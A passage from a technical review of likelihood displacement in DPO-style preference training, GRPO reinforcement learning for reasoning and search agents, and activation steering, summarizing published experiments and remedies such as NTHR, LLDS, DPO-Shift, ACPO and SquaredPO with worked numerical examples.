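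This need not contradict the refusal experiment. For the pairs written by a single model, Huang and Goyal sampled five responses to each prompt and used a reward model to pick the best and the worst, so the two usually differed in quality. Most of the refusal pairs contained two acceptable answers of similar quality. The pairs in the main *DCRM* datasets also differed considerably in wording, with average edit distances of 370 to 542 tokens. Their results therefore provide little evidence about pairs of nearly identical sentences, and they did not report whether the preferred responses became less likely.

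Huang and Goyal also found that a measure combining closeness with the reward gap predicted improvement better than either alone, with a correlation of 0.59. Similar pairs may therefore be useful when the remaining difference is what the model should learn, and risky when the difference is trivial and both answers are good.

Whether the fall does damage depends on which responses gain probability, as the first two rows of the table show. Refusals are unusually easy to check because a judge can sort every sampled response into one of two groups. Checking open-ended writing usually means comparing average scores before and after training, and a higher average can hide prompts on which the model's answers have become much worse.

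## Reinforcement learning and activation steering

Likelihood displacement isn't confined to DPO, because any method that lowers the probability of some answers can also lower the probability of others. Reinforcement learning makes answers that score badly less likely, and activation steering pushes a model away from unwanted behaviour without training it. Researchers have seen wanted answers become less likely under both methods, though the evidence on reinforcement learning is much more detailed.

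### How GRPO works

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a popular reinforcement learning method for problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and a program scores them, commonly with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each answer then gets an advantage, which is its score $r_i$ minus the group's average $\mu$, divided by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

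$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Training raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in answers with a negative advantage. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability far in one round.

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If seven are correct, each has an advantage of 0.38 and the single wrong answer has −2.65. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing.

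Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* that, when answers are scored 0 or 1, GRPO amounts to preference optimization between the correct and wrong answers in a group. The correct and wrong answers have equal total weight, so the pushes on any opening words that all the answers share cancel, as they do in DPO. Once the answers diverge, the penalty on a wrong answer can carry over to a correct one if their hidden states are similar.

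GRPO samples its answers from the model being trained, so it's almost fully on-policy. Ren expected the squeezing effect to be weaker for on-policy pairs, but correct answers can still lose likelihood under GRPO.

### Lazy likelihood displacement

Deng and colleagues call the problem lazy likelihood displacement. It occurs for a correct response $y^+$ if training has improved the objective and

$$\ln\pi_{\theta_{\text{fin}}}(y^+\mid x)<\ln\pi_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(y^+\mid x)+\epsilon$$

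where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that is zero or positive. With $\epsilon=0$, the inequality is the same as in Definition 1 for a single example. With a positive $\epsilon$, it also covers responses that became slightly more likely. If $\epsilon$ is 0.5 and a response's log-probability rises from −40 to −39.8, the response counts as lazily displaced even though it is now 22% more probable.

The definition gives no value for $\epsilon$, and a suitable value would depend on the question. Suppose a model already answers a question correctly 90% of the time. Training can multiply the total probability of correct answers by at most 1/0.9, which adds 0.105 to its logarithm. The average gain over freshly sampled correct answers can't exceed that either. For a question the model gets right half the time, the limit is 0.69. A small rise may therefore mean that there was little room for improvement,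 and not that the wrong answers got in the way. (Answers used in the update can gain more than the limit, because the model may memorize their wording.)

### What happens without the penalties

To isolate the effect of the wrong answers, Deng and colleagues compared GRPO with a version that learns from correct answers only. They sampled eight answers per question from three small models. Two Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, answered questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. A DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters answered questions from AIME, a harder competition. They kept only questions with both correct and wrong answers. For each question, they started from the original parameters, made a single update, and measured the average change in the log-probability of the correct answers.

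GRPO lowered the likelihood of the DeepSeek model's correct answers to many questions, which is displacement in the strict sense. In the Qwen models, the likelihood changed only slightly for many questions. When the researchers set every negative advantage to zero, the likelihood of correct answers rose much more, often several times as much on the questions where GRPO had done worst.

This result follows partly from the method, since training on correct answers alone is close to SFT, which raises the likelihood of its training responses. More surprisingly, some questions in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model were exceptions, and their correct answers gained less likelihood without the penalties than with them. The squeezing effect described in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* may explain this, because lowering the likelihood of a wrong answer raises the likelihood of whichever answer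 was already most likely, and that answer may be correct.

Removing the penalties also didn't improve the model's answers. After full training on MATH, this Qwen model averaged 39.84% on five mathematics benchmarks without the penalties and 41.14% with them. Tajwar and colleagues had likewise found that lowering some likelihoods is useful. So the aim is to keep most of the penalty and remove the part that harms correct answers.

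### Sparing the correct steps in wrong answers

On the questions where correct answers gained the least likelihood, the wrong answers were often nearly right, or had the right result in the wrong format. One question asks how many prime numbers below 30 are odd. A wrong answer lists all ten primes correctly but stops its list of odd numbers at 27, so it misses 29 and gets 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalizes every token in this answer equally, including the correct list of primes.

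Deng and colleagues extended Theorem 3 from the paper by Razin and colleagues to groups of answers. They used the result to give each question a score, which is higher when the hidden states of its wrong answers resemble those of its correct answers in ways that should limit gains in the correct answers' likelihood. They tested the score by ranking 57 AIME questions for the DeepSeek model. Five of the ten highest-scoring questions were also among the ten whose correct answers gained the least likelihood or lost the most, whereas a random ranking would match fewer than two on average. For the larger Qwen model, with 47 questions, six of the ten matched.

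Their remedy, called NTHR, applies the same idea to individual tokens. It estimates how much penalizing each token of a wrong answer would reduce the likelihood of the correct answers. If the estimate exceeds a threshold based on how strongly the correct answers support one another, NTHR shrinks or removes that token's penalty. In the example about primes, the tokens above the threshold included "odd", "prime" and "intersection".

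In the single-update test, NTHR improved the change in the correct answers' likelihood on every question. Removing the penalty from the same number of randomly chosen tokens helped much less, which rules out the explanation that any reduction in the penalties would have worked as well.

The full training runs measured the quality of the generator's answers, as average accuracy in percent on the five benchmarks:

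| Model and training data | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, MATH | 9.46 | 11.72 | 12.66 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH | 23.06 | 26.96 | 28.48 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 19.10 | 41.14 | 41.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepScaler | 19.10 | 37.80 | 39.60 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 31.36 | 33.88 | 36.30 |

NTHR has the higher average in every row, but the gains are small and uneven. The largest, 2.42 points for the 3B model, comes almost entirely from two short tests. The model solved one more problem on AIME 2024 and five more on AMC, another competition. Its scores fell by 1.0 point on MATH500 and 3.1 points on Olympiad. MATH500 scores are less noisy because the test has 500 problems. NTHR beat plain GRPO on MATH500 in three of the five comparisons and lost the other two. The likelihood results are therefore more convincing than the accuracy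 results.

Penalties for wrong answers may also harm training when valid answers are rare. In *ANCORA*, Yang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications for programs and then solve them, with a compiler as the checker. Without extra safeguards, the model produced fewer and fewer valid specifications. Yang suggests that occasional updates from a single success and many failures push the model in unreliable directions, but calls this mechanism plausible, not proved. The evidence is the share of valid outputs, which doesn't show whether correct answers lost likelihood.

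### Collapse in search agents

The most serious consequences appear in models that learn to use a search engine. Such a model writes a query, reads the returned passages, and then searches again or answers. GRPO training of these agents often fails abruptly, with the reward falling to zero. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces the failure to lazy likelihood displacement.

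They describe three phases:

1. At first, the likelihood of correct responses stays almost flat while the reward rises.
2. From about step 60 to step 120, the likelihood falls slowly. The reward keeps rising, and the size of the updates stays stable.
3. After about step 120, the likelihood drops sharply and the updates grow rapidly. The reward starts to decline, and soon the updates are so large that training collapses.

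The first phase counts as lazy displacement only because of the tolerance $\epsilon$. In the second phase, the agent was still improving. Its rising reward means that correct responses as a whole were becoming more likely, so the fall must have come from changes in wording, like most of the fall in the refusal experiment. The agent was spreading its probability over more ways of searching and reasoning, which is harmless by itself. Displacement that seems harmless can still come before a breakdown.

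Training curves usually track fresh responses at each step rather than the same ones, which limits their value as evidence. Deng and colleagues therefore repeated the single-update test with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at several stages of training. Between steps 120 and 140, one update lowered the average likelihood of the correct responses on more than half of the questions. This is displacement in the strict sense, because the test compares the likelihood of the same responses before and after the update.

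They give two causes. One is that wrong responses often contain correct actions. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong responses began with a search that found the same documents as a correct response. GRPO penalizes these searches because the final answer was wrong. Their likelihood fell faster than that of the next action, and eventually the model began its responses with random tokens.

The other cause is that search results are text the model didn't write. These results put the model in unfamiliar contexts, where it assigns lower probability to its own next words, and the effect grows with each further search. Improbable responses tend to have larger gradients, so the penalties on them have more influence on training.

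The two causes probably work together. The likelihood of a good search falls only if the penalty from wrong responses is stronger than the reinforcement from correct ones. If they were equal, they would cancel and the likelihood would stay flat, as in the first phase. Low probabilities can make the penalty stronger, and each fall makes the responses less probable, which strengthens the next penalty. Deng and colleagues call this loop a death spiral.

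### A penalty for falling likelihood

Their fix, LLDS, adds a second loss to GRPO. It covers responses whose advantage is zero or positive and compares the log-probability of each token with its value under the model that generated the response. For one action, such as a search query, write $\Delta_k$ for the amount by which token $k$ has fallen. Apart from an average over all tokens, the penalty is

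$$\mathbb{1}\Big[\sum_k\Delta_k>0\Big]\sum_k\max(0,\Delta_k)$$

The first factor is 1 if the action as a whole has become less likely and 0 otherwise. If three tokens change by −0.5, −0.1 and +0.2, the action has lost 0.4 in total, and the penalty is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. If the third token gains 0.9 instead, the action has become more likely and there is no penalty, even though two of its tokens have become less likely.

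Training with ordinary GRPO collapsed within 300 steps in all four models that Deng and colleagues trained, while none collapsed with LLDS. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, training collapsed at around step 200 without the LLDS penalty and at around step 220 with a penalty weight of 0.01. A weight of 0.2 prevented the collapse.

These results are good evidence that limiting the fall in likelihood prevents collapse. They're weaker evidence that displacement caused the collapse, because the penalty also keeps the model closer to its previous version, which can stabilize training by itself. A run that restrained randomly chosen tokens by the same amount would help separate the two explanations, as the random control did for NTHR.

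Answer quality improved as well. The scores below are the average share of answers that exactly match the reference on seven question-answering benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.312 | 0.360 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.336 | 0.441 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.350 | 0.480 | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.396 | 0.483 | 22% |

The first model tended to search only once. A variant of LLDS that protects the final answer less, to encourage more searches, raised the model's score to 0.440. The paper's abstract reports this improvement as 45.2%, but it is 41% when calculated from the scores in the results table.

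The GRPO scores come from an earlier paper on search agents and belong to the best version of each model before collapse. Using the best version favours GRPO, but the two columns come from different experiments, and the new runs allowed at most three turns instead of four, for example. Part of the gain may come from being able to train for longer. PPO, an older reinforcement learning method that is more stable in this setting, reached 0.431 with the 7B base model, so a stable method without LLDS closes more than half of the gap between 0.350 and 0.480.

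Both GRPO studies tested models as generators. They didn't ask whether the trained models had become better or worse at judging answers.

### Activation steering

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs and leaves its parameters alone. To obtain a steering vector $v$, researchers commonly collect examples with and without some behaviour, record the model's hidden states at one layer, and subtract the average for the second group from the average for the first. While the model writes, they add the vector to its hidden state at that layer:

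$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

$\alpha$ sets the steering strength, and a negative value steers away from the behaviour. Steering uses no preference loss, so Definition 1 doesn't apply. But something similar can happen if the vector suppresses an unwanted answer without making the wanted one more likely.

Suppose the vector enters at the last layer, so that each token's score changes by $\alpha$ times the inner product of its own vector with $v$. In this invented case, each unit of strength raises the wanted answer's score by 1, lowers the unwanted answer's by 2, and raises a third answer's by 1.5:

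| Strength | Wanted | Unwanted | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.001 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.25 | below 0.001 | 0.75 |

At a strength of 2, the unwanted answer's probability is close to zero, but the wanted answer is also less probable than before steering. This happens because the vector raises the third answer's score even more than the wanted answer's, and at high strength the answer whose score rises fastest gets nearly all the probability. If the vector had lowered only the unwanted answer's score, the probabilities of the other two answers would have risen by the same factor.

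Comparing only the wanted and unwanted answers would miss this. The logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities grows by 3 with each unit of steering strength, so steering seems to keep improving, much as the DPO margin can grow while the preferred response becomes less likely. In practice, researchers usually add the vector at a middle layer, and later layers transform its effect, so the scores may not change this regularly.

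### Scoring wanted and unwanted answers separately

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, proposed a test that measures the two kinds of answer separately. They took 50 open-ended prompts for each of several behaviours and had GPT-4 write two continuations of each prompt, one showing the behaviour and one showing its opposite. They measured the likelihood of both continuations in Llama 2 7B Chat, with and without steering. The table shows average changes over the half of each behaviour's prompts where the model's initial preference for the behaviour was weakest. The first row uses Inference-Time Intervention, which adjusts selected attention heads, and the others use Contrastive Activation Addition, the subtraction method described above.

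| Steering | Wanted continuations | Unwanted continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Towards truthfulness | +0.06 | −0.07 |
| Away from hallucination | +0.02 | −0.07 |
| Towards accepting correction | −0.001 | −0.04 |
| Towards short-sighted choices | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The gap between wanted and unwanted continuations widened in every row, but in the last row both became less likely, and in the third the likelihood of the wanted continuations barely changed. Steering away from hallucination worked mostly by making the unwanted text less likely. Pres and colleagues point out that a developer may want this, for instance to reduce toxic output.

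These numbers are rescaled likelihoods, not raw log-probabilities. The researchers rescaled the steered and unsteered values separately, so part of a small change could come from the rescaling. The continuations also came from another model, and Llama might never have generated them.

A steering vector can suppress one wording of an unwanted answer while boosting another, as happened with one of their prompts. The prompt offers a new car now or a better model in a year, and begins the reply with "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the". Steering towards short-sighted choices made "immediate" a likely next word, with a probability of 0.39. But it also raised the probability of "latter", which means waiting, from 0.31 to 0.39, while lowering that of "wait" from 0.14 to 0.002 or less.

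Very strong steering can damage the output as a whole. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) steered Tülu-3-8B, an open model, along a refusal vector and had a separate model label its responses. When they steered toward compliance on one set of prompts, increasing the strength reduced the share of responses with the target behaviour from 91% to 26% and raised the share of repetitive, degenerate responses from 27% to 100%. Degenerate responses also became common when they steered toward refusal, but the target behaviour stayed at 95% or above at high strength, perhaps because a repetitive refusal still counts as a refusal. The labels describe finished responses, so they don't show how the likelihood of any particular answer changed.

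Neither Pres and colleagues nor Bodin and colleagues tested a steered model as a validator. Successful steering on one kind of prompt does not reliably predict success on another. When Pres and colleagues steered Llama towards accepting correction, it agreed to a change in its programming if the question offered options A and B, but without the options it answered that it could not change without proper authorization. The effect of steering on a model's "Yes" or "No" about somebody else's answer would have to be measured separately.

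## Training methods that keep preferred answers likely

Most remedies for displacement in DPO change how hard training pushes on the two responses in a pair, or which pairs it uses. Suppose a small step moves the parameters along $a\,g^+-b\,g^-$, where $g^+$ and $g^-$ are again the gradients of the two log-probabilities and $a$ and $b$ are positive weights. The preferred response becomes more likely if

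$$\frac{a}{b}>\frac{g^+\cdot g^-}{\|g^+\|^2}$$

DPO always sets $a=b$, which gives the condition from Jian and colleagues. In the earlier example with two-dimensional token vectors, the right side was 0.79/0.29, or about 2.7, so the preferred token lost probability. A developer can choose pairs for which the right side is small, push harder on the preferred response, or push less hard on the dispreferred one. The condition covers one pair at a time, so even if a preferred response meets it, training on other pairs can still lower that response's probability.

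### Choosing the pairs

Razin and colleagues tried the first option in their refusal experiment. They scored every pair with the length-corrected CHES score and ran ordinary DPO on the 5% with the lowest scores. They compared this with two alternatives. One added an SFT term to DPO and used all the pairs. The other replaced the models' own responses with "gold" ones from SORRY-Bench, written by a range of other models and labelled by people. Each gold pair contained a refusal and a non-refusal.

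| Training | Change in log-probability of preferred responses, Gemma-2B-IT | Same, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large drop |
| DPO with SFT term, all pairs | +20.2 | +28.6 | No drop |
| DPO, gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | No drop |
| DPO, lowest-scoring 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Larger rise than with the SFT term |

Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results. Beyond that, refusals became rarer, as they had with the full data.

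Filtering therefore led to more refusals than the SFT term did, even though it left the preferred responses far less likely. Razin and colleagues didn't test why, but the difference may come from which pairs each run used. The SFT run still used the many pairs with two refusals, which contain almost no information about whether to refuse. It also used the pairs with two non-refusals, where the preferred response complies with an unsafe request, so the SFT term trained the model directly to comply. Filtering favours pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal, because they tend to have lower scores, and the main difference between the responses in those pairs is the refusal itself.

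The SFT term also adds likelihood that does little good. By the calculation used for the unfiltered run, raising Llama's refusal rate to 100% would account for only about 0.3 of the 28.6-unit gain, so nearly all of the gain must reflect greater certainty about the exact wording of responses.

Tuning is unlikely to explain the difference. The researchers tried three strengths for the SFT term and kept the one with the highest refusal rate on the training prompts, while the filtered runs used the same learning rate as the full-data runs.

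The amount of training is harder to rule out as an explanation. Removing unsuitable prompts and setting aside the test set left about 370 pairs, so the selected 5% is only about 18. With the reported settings of one pass in batches of 32, this would be a single update, compared with about twelve for the full data. A shorter run would limit the harm from bad pairs, though it could hardly raise refusals above their starting level by itself. Training on 18 randomly chosen pairs would show how much of the benefit comes from the selection, but this was not one of the four runs compared.

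The gold pairs behaved differently from the filtered ones because other models wrote them. Such responses usually start out improbable, so their likelihood has plenty of room to rise. The comparison is not entirely even, since the gold runs used one-fifth the learning rate. Gold data also requires human labels, which CHES filtering does not.

The main drawback of filtering is that it discards data. Losing 85% or more of the pairs may not matter when the only goal is refusal, but models learn many skills from a general dataset, and some of those skills may depend on pairs with high scores. Huang and Goyal, for instance, found larger gains from pairs with closer wording. The refusal experiment also measured only what the trained models wrote, and didn't test them as judges.

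### Adding a push towards the preferred response

An SFT term is the most direct way to raise the left side of the condition. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the term. Razin and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, it adds $\lambda\|g^+\|^2$ to the rate at which the preferred log-probability changes. This quantity is never negative.

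How large $\lambda$ must be depends on the strength of DPO's own push, which is

$$c=\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(m_\theta-m_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The weights are then $a=c+\lambda$ and $b=c$. With $\beta=0.1$, $c$ starts at 0.05, so in the two-dimensional example a $\lambda$ of about 0.09 would be just enough to stop the fall. As the margin grows, $c$ shrinks but $\lambda$ doesn't. Once the margin has grown by 30, $c$ is about 0.005 and the same $\lambda$ makes $a$ about 20 times as large as $b$. Late in training, the combined loss is therefore close to plain SFT on the preferred responses. This protects their likelihood well, but the model also keeps imitating them after it has learned to rank the pair, even if they are mediocre.

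DPO-Positive, the modified loss from Pal's team, applies the extra push only when it is needed. Write $\Delta^+$ and $\Delta^-$ for the log-ratios of the two responses, meaning their log-probabilities under the model minus those under the reference model. The loss on a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta^+-\Delta^--\lambda\max(0,-\Delta^+)\big]\Big)$$

This method is identical to DPO while the preferred response is at least as likely as under the reference model. Once the response is less likely than that, $a/b$ becomes $1+\lambda$, so in the example a $\lambda$ above 1.7 would push its likelihood back up. If the likelihood rises during training and then falls, the method remains identical to DPO until the likelihood is back at its starting value.

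Pal's and Pang's teams both reported better results than with DPO, but later tests are less favourable. In the refusal experiment, the SFT term stopped the damage but helped less than better data did. Shi and colleagues found that raising likelihood with such a term did not reliably improve answers. The term looks more useful as protection against a collapse than as a general improvement.

It also adds a setting that developers have to tune. The best of the three strengths Razin and colleagues tried was 0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma. When they replaced DPO with IPO, whose loss has a larger scale, the best strength was 1,000 for both models.

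### Weakening the push against the dispreferred response

*DPO-Shift* multiplies the dispreferred response's implicit reward by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta^+-f\,\beta\Delta^-\big)$$

This makes $a/b$ equal to $1/f$. For a single step on a single pair, it moves the parameters in the same direction as adding an SFT term with $\lambda=c(1-f)/f$. The two methods differ later because under DPO-Shift both pushes shrink together as the loss approaches zero.

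The paper's main theorem compares one step of DPO-Shift with one step of DPO. The difference in the preferred log-probability is $1-f$ times a positive multiple of $g^+\cdot g^-$, averaged over the pairs. A smaller $f$ therefore raises the preferred log-probability more when the two gradients point in similar directions, and lowers it relative to DPO when they point in opposite directions. A second formula gives the change in a smoothed version of reward accuracy. Its sign depends on $g^+\cdot g^--\|g^-\|^2$, which was negative for 81.7% of the UltraFeedback test pairs under Llama 3-8B after SFT, so for most pairs a smaller $f$ also slows the separation of the two responses.

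The two-dimensional example shows how steep this trade-off can be:

| $f$ | Change in log-probability, preferred | Change, dispreferred | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −0.50 | −1.50 | +1.00 |
| 0.95 | −0.46 | −1.39 | +0.93 |
| 0.75 | −0.30 | −0.93 | +0.63 |
| 0.50 | −0.11 | −0.36 | +0.25 |
| 0.37 | 0.00 | −0.05 | +0.05 |

Making $f$ small enough to stop the preferred answer's likelihood from falling also nearly stops the margin from growing. The tradeoff is less severe when the two answers in a pair have less similar gradients.

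*DPO-Shift* recommends values of $f$ close to 1. A value of 0.95 barely changes a single step in the table, yet in the paper's experiments it made held-out preferred responses much more likely than DPO did. The effect may build up because the loss now rises when both responses' log-probabilities fall by the same amount. Under DPO, cases A and B from the first section have the same loss of 0.22, although the preferred response gains 4 units in case A and loses 4 in case B. With $f=0.95$, the losses are 0.231 and 0.239, so training slightly favors case A at every step. The paper also tests raising or lowering $f$ steadily during training.

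*DPO-Shift* reports that its models could outperform DPO on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, and consistently beat DPO when their answers were compared directly. The models were Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B, trained on UltraFeedback. Their reward accuracy on held-out pairs dropped slightly. Reward accuracy measures how well a model's likelihoods rank answers, not the verdicts it would give if asked to judge them.

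### A weight that changes during training

*ACPO* computes the weight anew as training proceeds. Write $r^+=\beta\Delta^+$ and $r^-=\beta\Delta^-$ for the implicit rewards. The method sets a target $\tau=\delta\,(|y^+|+|y^-|)$ that grows with the combined length of the responses, and then uses

$$\hat\alpha=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{r^+-\tau}{r^-},\,0,\,1\right),\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r^+-\hat\alpha\,r^-\big)$$

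"Clip" limits the value to the stated range, and training treats $\hat\alpha$ as a constant when it computes gradients. With $\delta=0.1$, two responses with 20 tokens in total have a target of 2. If $r^+=1$ and $r^-=-2$, the gap of 3 exceeds the target, and the weight drops to $(1-2)/(-2)=0.5$. If the gap were below the target, the formula would give more than 1, and clipping would set the weight to 1, which gives ordinary DPO.

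The paper's experiments use a narrower range, from 0.3 to 0.95, so the method is the same as DPO-Shift with a factor of 0.95 until a pair reaches its target.

The paper attributes the benefit to less pressure on the dispreferred response, but part of it may come from continuing to push the preferred response up after DPO would have nearly stopped. The size of each push also depends on how far the loss still is from zero. Under DPO, a gap of 3 leaves both pushes at about 0.05. With the weight at 0.5, the expression inside $\sigma$ is only 2, so the preferred response gets a push of 0.12 and the dispreferred one 0.06. Both pushes are stronger than under DPO, especially the one on the preferred response.

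The paper's analysis also concentrates on negative values of $r^-$. If $r^-$ is positive, meaning the dispreferred response has become more likely, and $r^+$ is below the target, the formula gives a negative number. Clipping then sets the weight to its minimum, so the penalty on the dispreferred response is weakest when a penalty is most needed.

The experiments trained the 14- and 8-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3, a model that answers questions about images, on about 320,000 preference pairs. The pairs came from a private dataset, so outside researchers can't repeat the training exactly. By the end of training, the average implicit reward of the preferred responses was about +10 with ACPO and +2 with DPO. With $\beta=0.1$, these are gains of about 100 and 20 units of log-probability over the reference model. ACPO's margin was also slightly larger, at about 30 compared with 27 for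 DPO, so on average it avoided the trade-off that *DPO-Shift* describes.

POPE, a benchmark that asks yes-or-no questions about which objects an image contains, gives the clearest results on quality:

| Model size | Before preference tuning | DPO | DPO-Shift | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 88.48 | 86.89 | 89.00 | 89.22 |
| 8 billion | 88.80 | 86.85 | 86.87 | 89.32 |

Something other than a net loss of likelihood must have contributed to DPO's lower scores, which the paper attributes to displacement. DPO left the preferred responses more likely than they were before training, yet the POPE score fell below its starting point. The comparison with DPO-Shift also suggests that other factors matter. DPO-Shift raised the preferred reward only about half as much as ACPO but nearly matched ACPO's score with the larger model.

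Removing parts of the method helps show which ones produce the gain. Fixing the weight at 1 turns the method back into DPO. This returned the larger model's POPE score to 86.89 but left its score on MMBench, a broader test, at 0.830. Replacing the length-dependent target with a fixed one lowered MMBench to 0.808 and POPE to 88.51.

Gemini also compared the models' answers and preferred ACPO's to those from every other method. The trained models never judged other answers themselves. POPE has them answer "yes" or "no", but to questions about the contents of an image.

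### Changing the penalty

The remedies above adjust the DPO loss after the fact. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, go back to the objective behind it, which rewards good answers and penalizes distance from the reference model. DPO measures that distance with the KL divergence, but other measures are possible. Write $\rho=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the ratio between a response's new and old probability. Choosing a function $f$, unrelated to the factor in *DPO-Shift*, gives a penalty equal to the average of $f(\rho)$ over the reference model's responses. The loss on a pair becomes

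$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(\rho^+)-\beta f'(\rho^-)\big)$$

where $f'$ is the derivative of $f$. The KL divergence corresponds to $f(t)=t\ln t$, whose derivative is $\ln t+1$. The ones cancel, and the DPO loss comes back.

Pipano and colleagues show that, for reasonably smooth functions $f$, this loss follows from the objective exactly when $f'(t)$ goes to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero. The penalty then rises so steeply near zero that the best solution gives every response some probability. Earlier work also required $f$ to be convex, meaning that its graph never bends downward, but convexity is unnecessary.

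A second condition concerns displacement. The same loss follows from a different objective, whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset, so minimizing the loss doesn't guarantee that the model stays close to the reference model on other responses. Suppose $f$ has its minimum at a ratio $\rho=c$ of at most 1, and some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as any response in it. Then the best solution to this second objective gives no response in the dataset more than $c$ times its probability under the reference model. Above that ratio, moving probability to the outside response lowers the penalty without lowering the reward.

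For DPO, $c$ is $1/e$, or about 0.37, so the preferred response would have to lose at least 63% of its probability. Pipano and colleagues call a function displacement-resistant if its minimum is at 1 or above.

The result has two limits as an explanation. A fall to 37% is one unit of log-probability, while the falls in the refusal experiment were tens of units. The proof also assumes that the outside response has a reward at least as high, so the displacement would be benign if the reward were accurate. But the reward may be inaccurate for responses outside the training data, because the data provide no direct evidence of their quality.

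Their own loss, SquaredPO, uses $f(t)=\tfrac12(\ln t)^2$, which has its minimum at 1. Since $f'(t)=(\ln t)/t$, the loss on a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\rho^+}\ln\rho^+-\frac{\beta}{\rho^-}\ln\rho^-\right)$$

This method is DPO with a separate $\beta$ for each response, and that $\beta$ increases as the response becomes less likely. Pipano and colleagues argue that training therefore pushes back harder when a preferred response's likelihood starts to fall.

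Within a single pair, however, the weights favour the preferred response less than under DPO. Differentiating the loss gives each response a weight proportional to $(1-\ln\rho)/\rho$. If the preferred response has fallen to half its old probability and the dispreferred one to a tenth, these weights are about 3.4 and 33, so $a/b$ is only 0.1. The smaller falls in likelihood under SquaredPO are probably due largely to how quickly its loss approaches zero. Suppose $\beta=0.01$, the value used in the SquaredPO experiments, and the dispreferred response falls to 1% of its old probability while the preferred one doesn't change. The SquaredPO loss drops from 0.69 to 0.01, but the DPO loss drops only to 0.67, which leaves much more loss for further training to reduce.

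Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts, with DPO and with SquaredPO, for four epochs (passes through the data). Preferred responses still lost likelihood under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO, and the most extreme falls disappeared. Among preferred responses whose likelihood fell in the first epoch, 99.63% kept falling in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO.

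GPT-4 compared the trained models' summaries with those of the original model on 512 validation posts. The table includes χPO, an earlier loss with a different $f$, and gives win rates in percent:

| Loss | Minimum of $f$ | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.37 | 51.8 | 45.0 | 34.7 |
| χPO | 0.57 | 51.2 | 48.9 | 48.3 |
| SquaredPO | 1 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 51.0 |

After four epochs, the order of the win rates matches the order of the minima, as the theory would suggest, although the three losses also differ in other ways. SquaredPO prevented the decline, but its win rate was barely above 50%, which would mean no difference from the original model. Stopping DPO after one epoch worked at least as well. After one epoch, SquaredPO and DPO also scored nearly the same on two general benchmarks (7.924 and 7.925 on MT-Bench). The experiments used standard settings for DPO and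 untuned settings for SquaredPO, which may have hurt SquaredPO's results. A DPO run with a larger $\beta$ would be a useful comparison because it would also stay closer to the reference model.

SquaredPO needs no extra setting or data. It does not guarantee that displacement won't occur, because Pipano and colleagues prove only that their condition is necessary to prevent it. The condition may not be sufficient, since the loss is practically zero even if the preferred response falls to 1% of its old probability and the dispreferred one to 0.1%. Their experiments, too, measure the model as a generator, with GPT-4 as the judge.

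*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* keeps the training goal but changes the optimizer, comparing slightly altered versions of the model instead of relying on gradients alone. The single-pair checks described earlier do not establish whether this method would prevent displacement across a whole dataset.

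## How displacement could reach a validator, and how to test for it

Most of the experiments described so far measured the answers a model writes, not its judgments of answers. Displacement can harm a validator only if it also affects those judgments. This could happen if the validator shares the generator's parameters, uses an answer's likelihood as its score, was itself trained on preference pairs, or is a separate model that reads the generator's new answers. Each of these four routes requires assumptions beyond displacement itself.

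### One model that answers and judges

Suppose one set of parameters serves both roles. As a validator, the model gives an answer the log-odds

$$s=\ln\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{No})}$$

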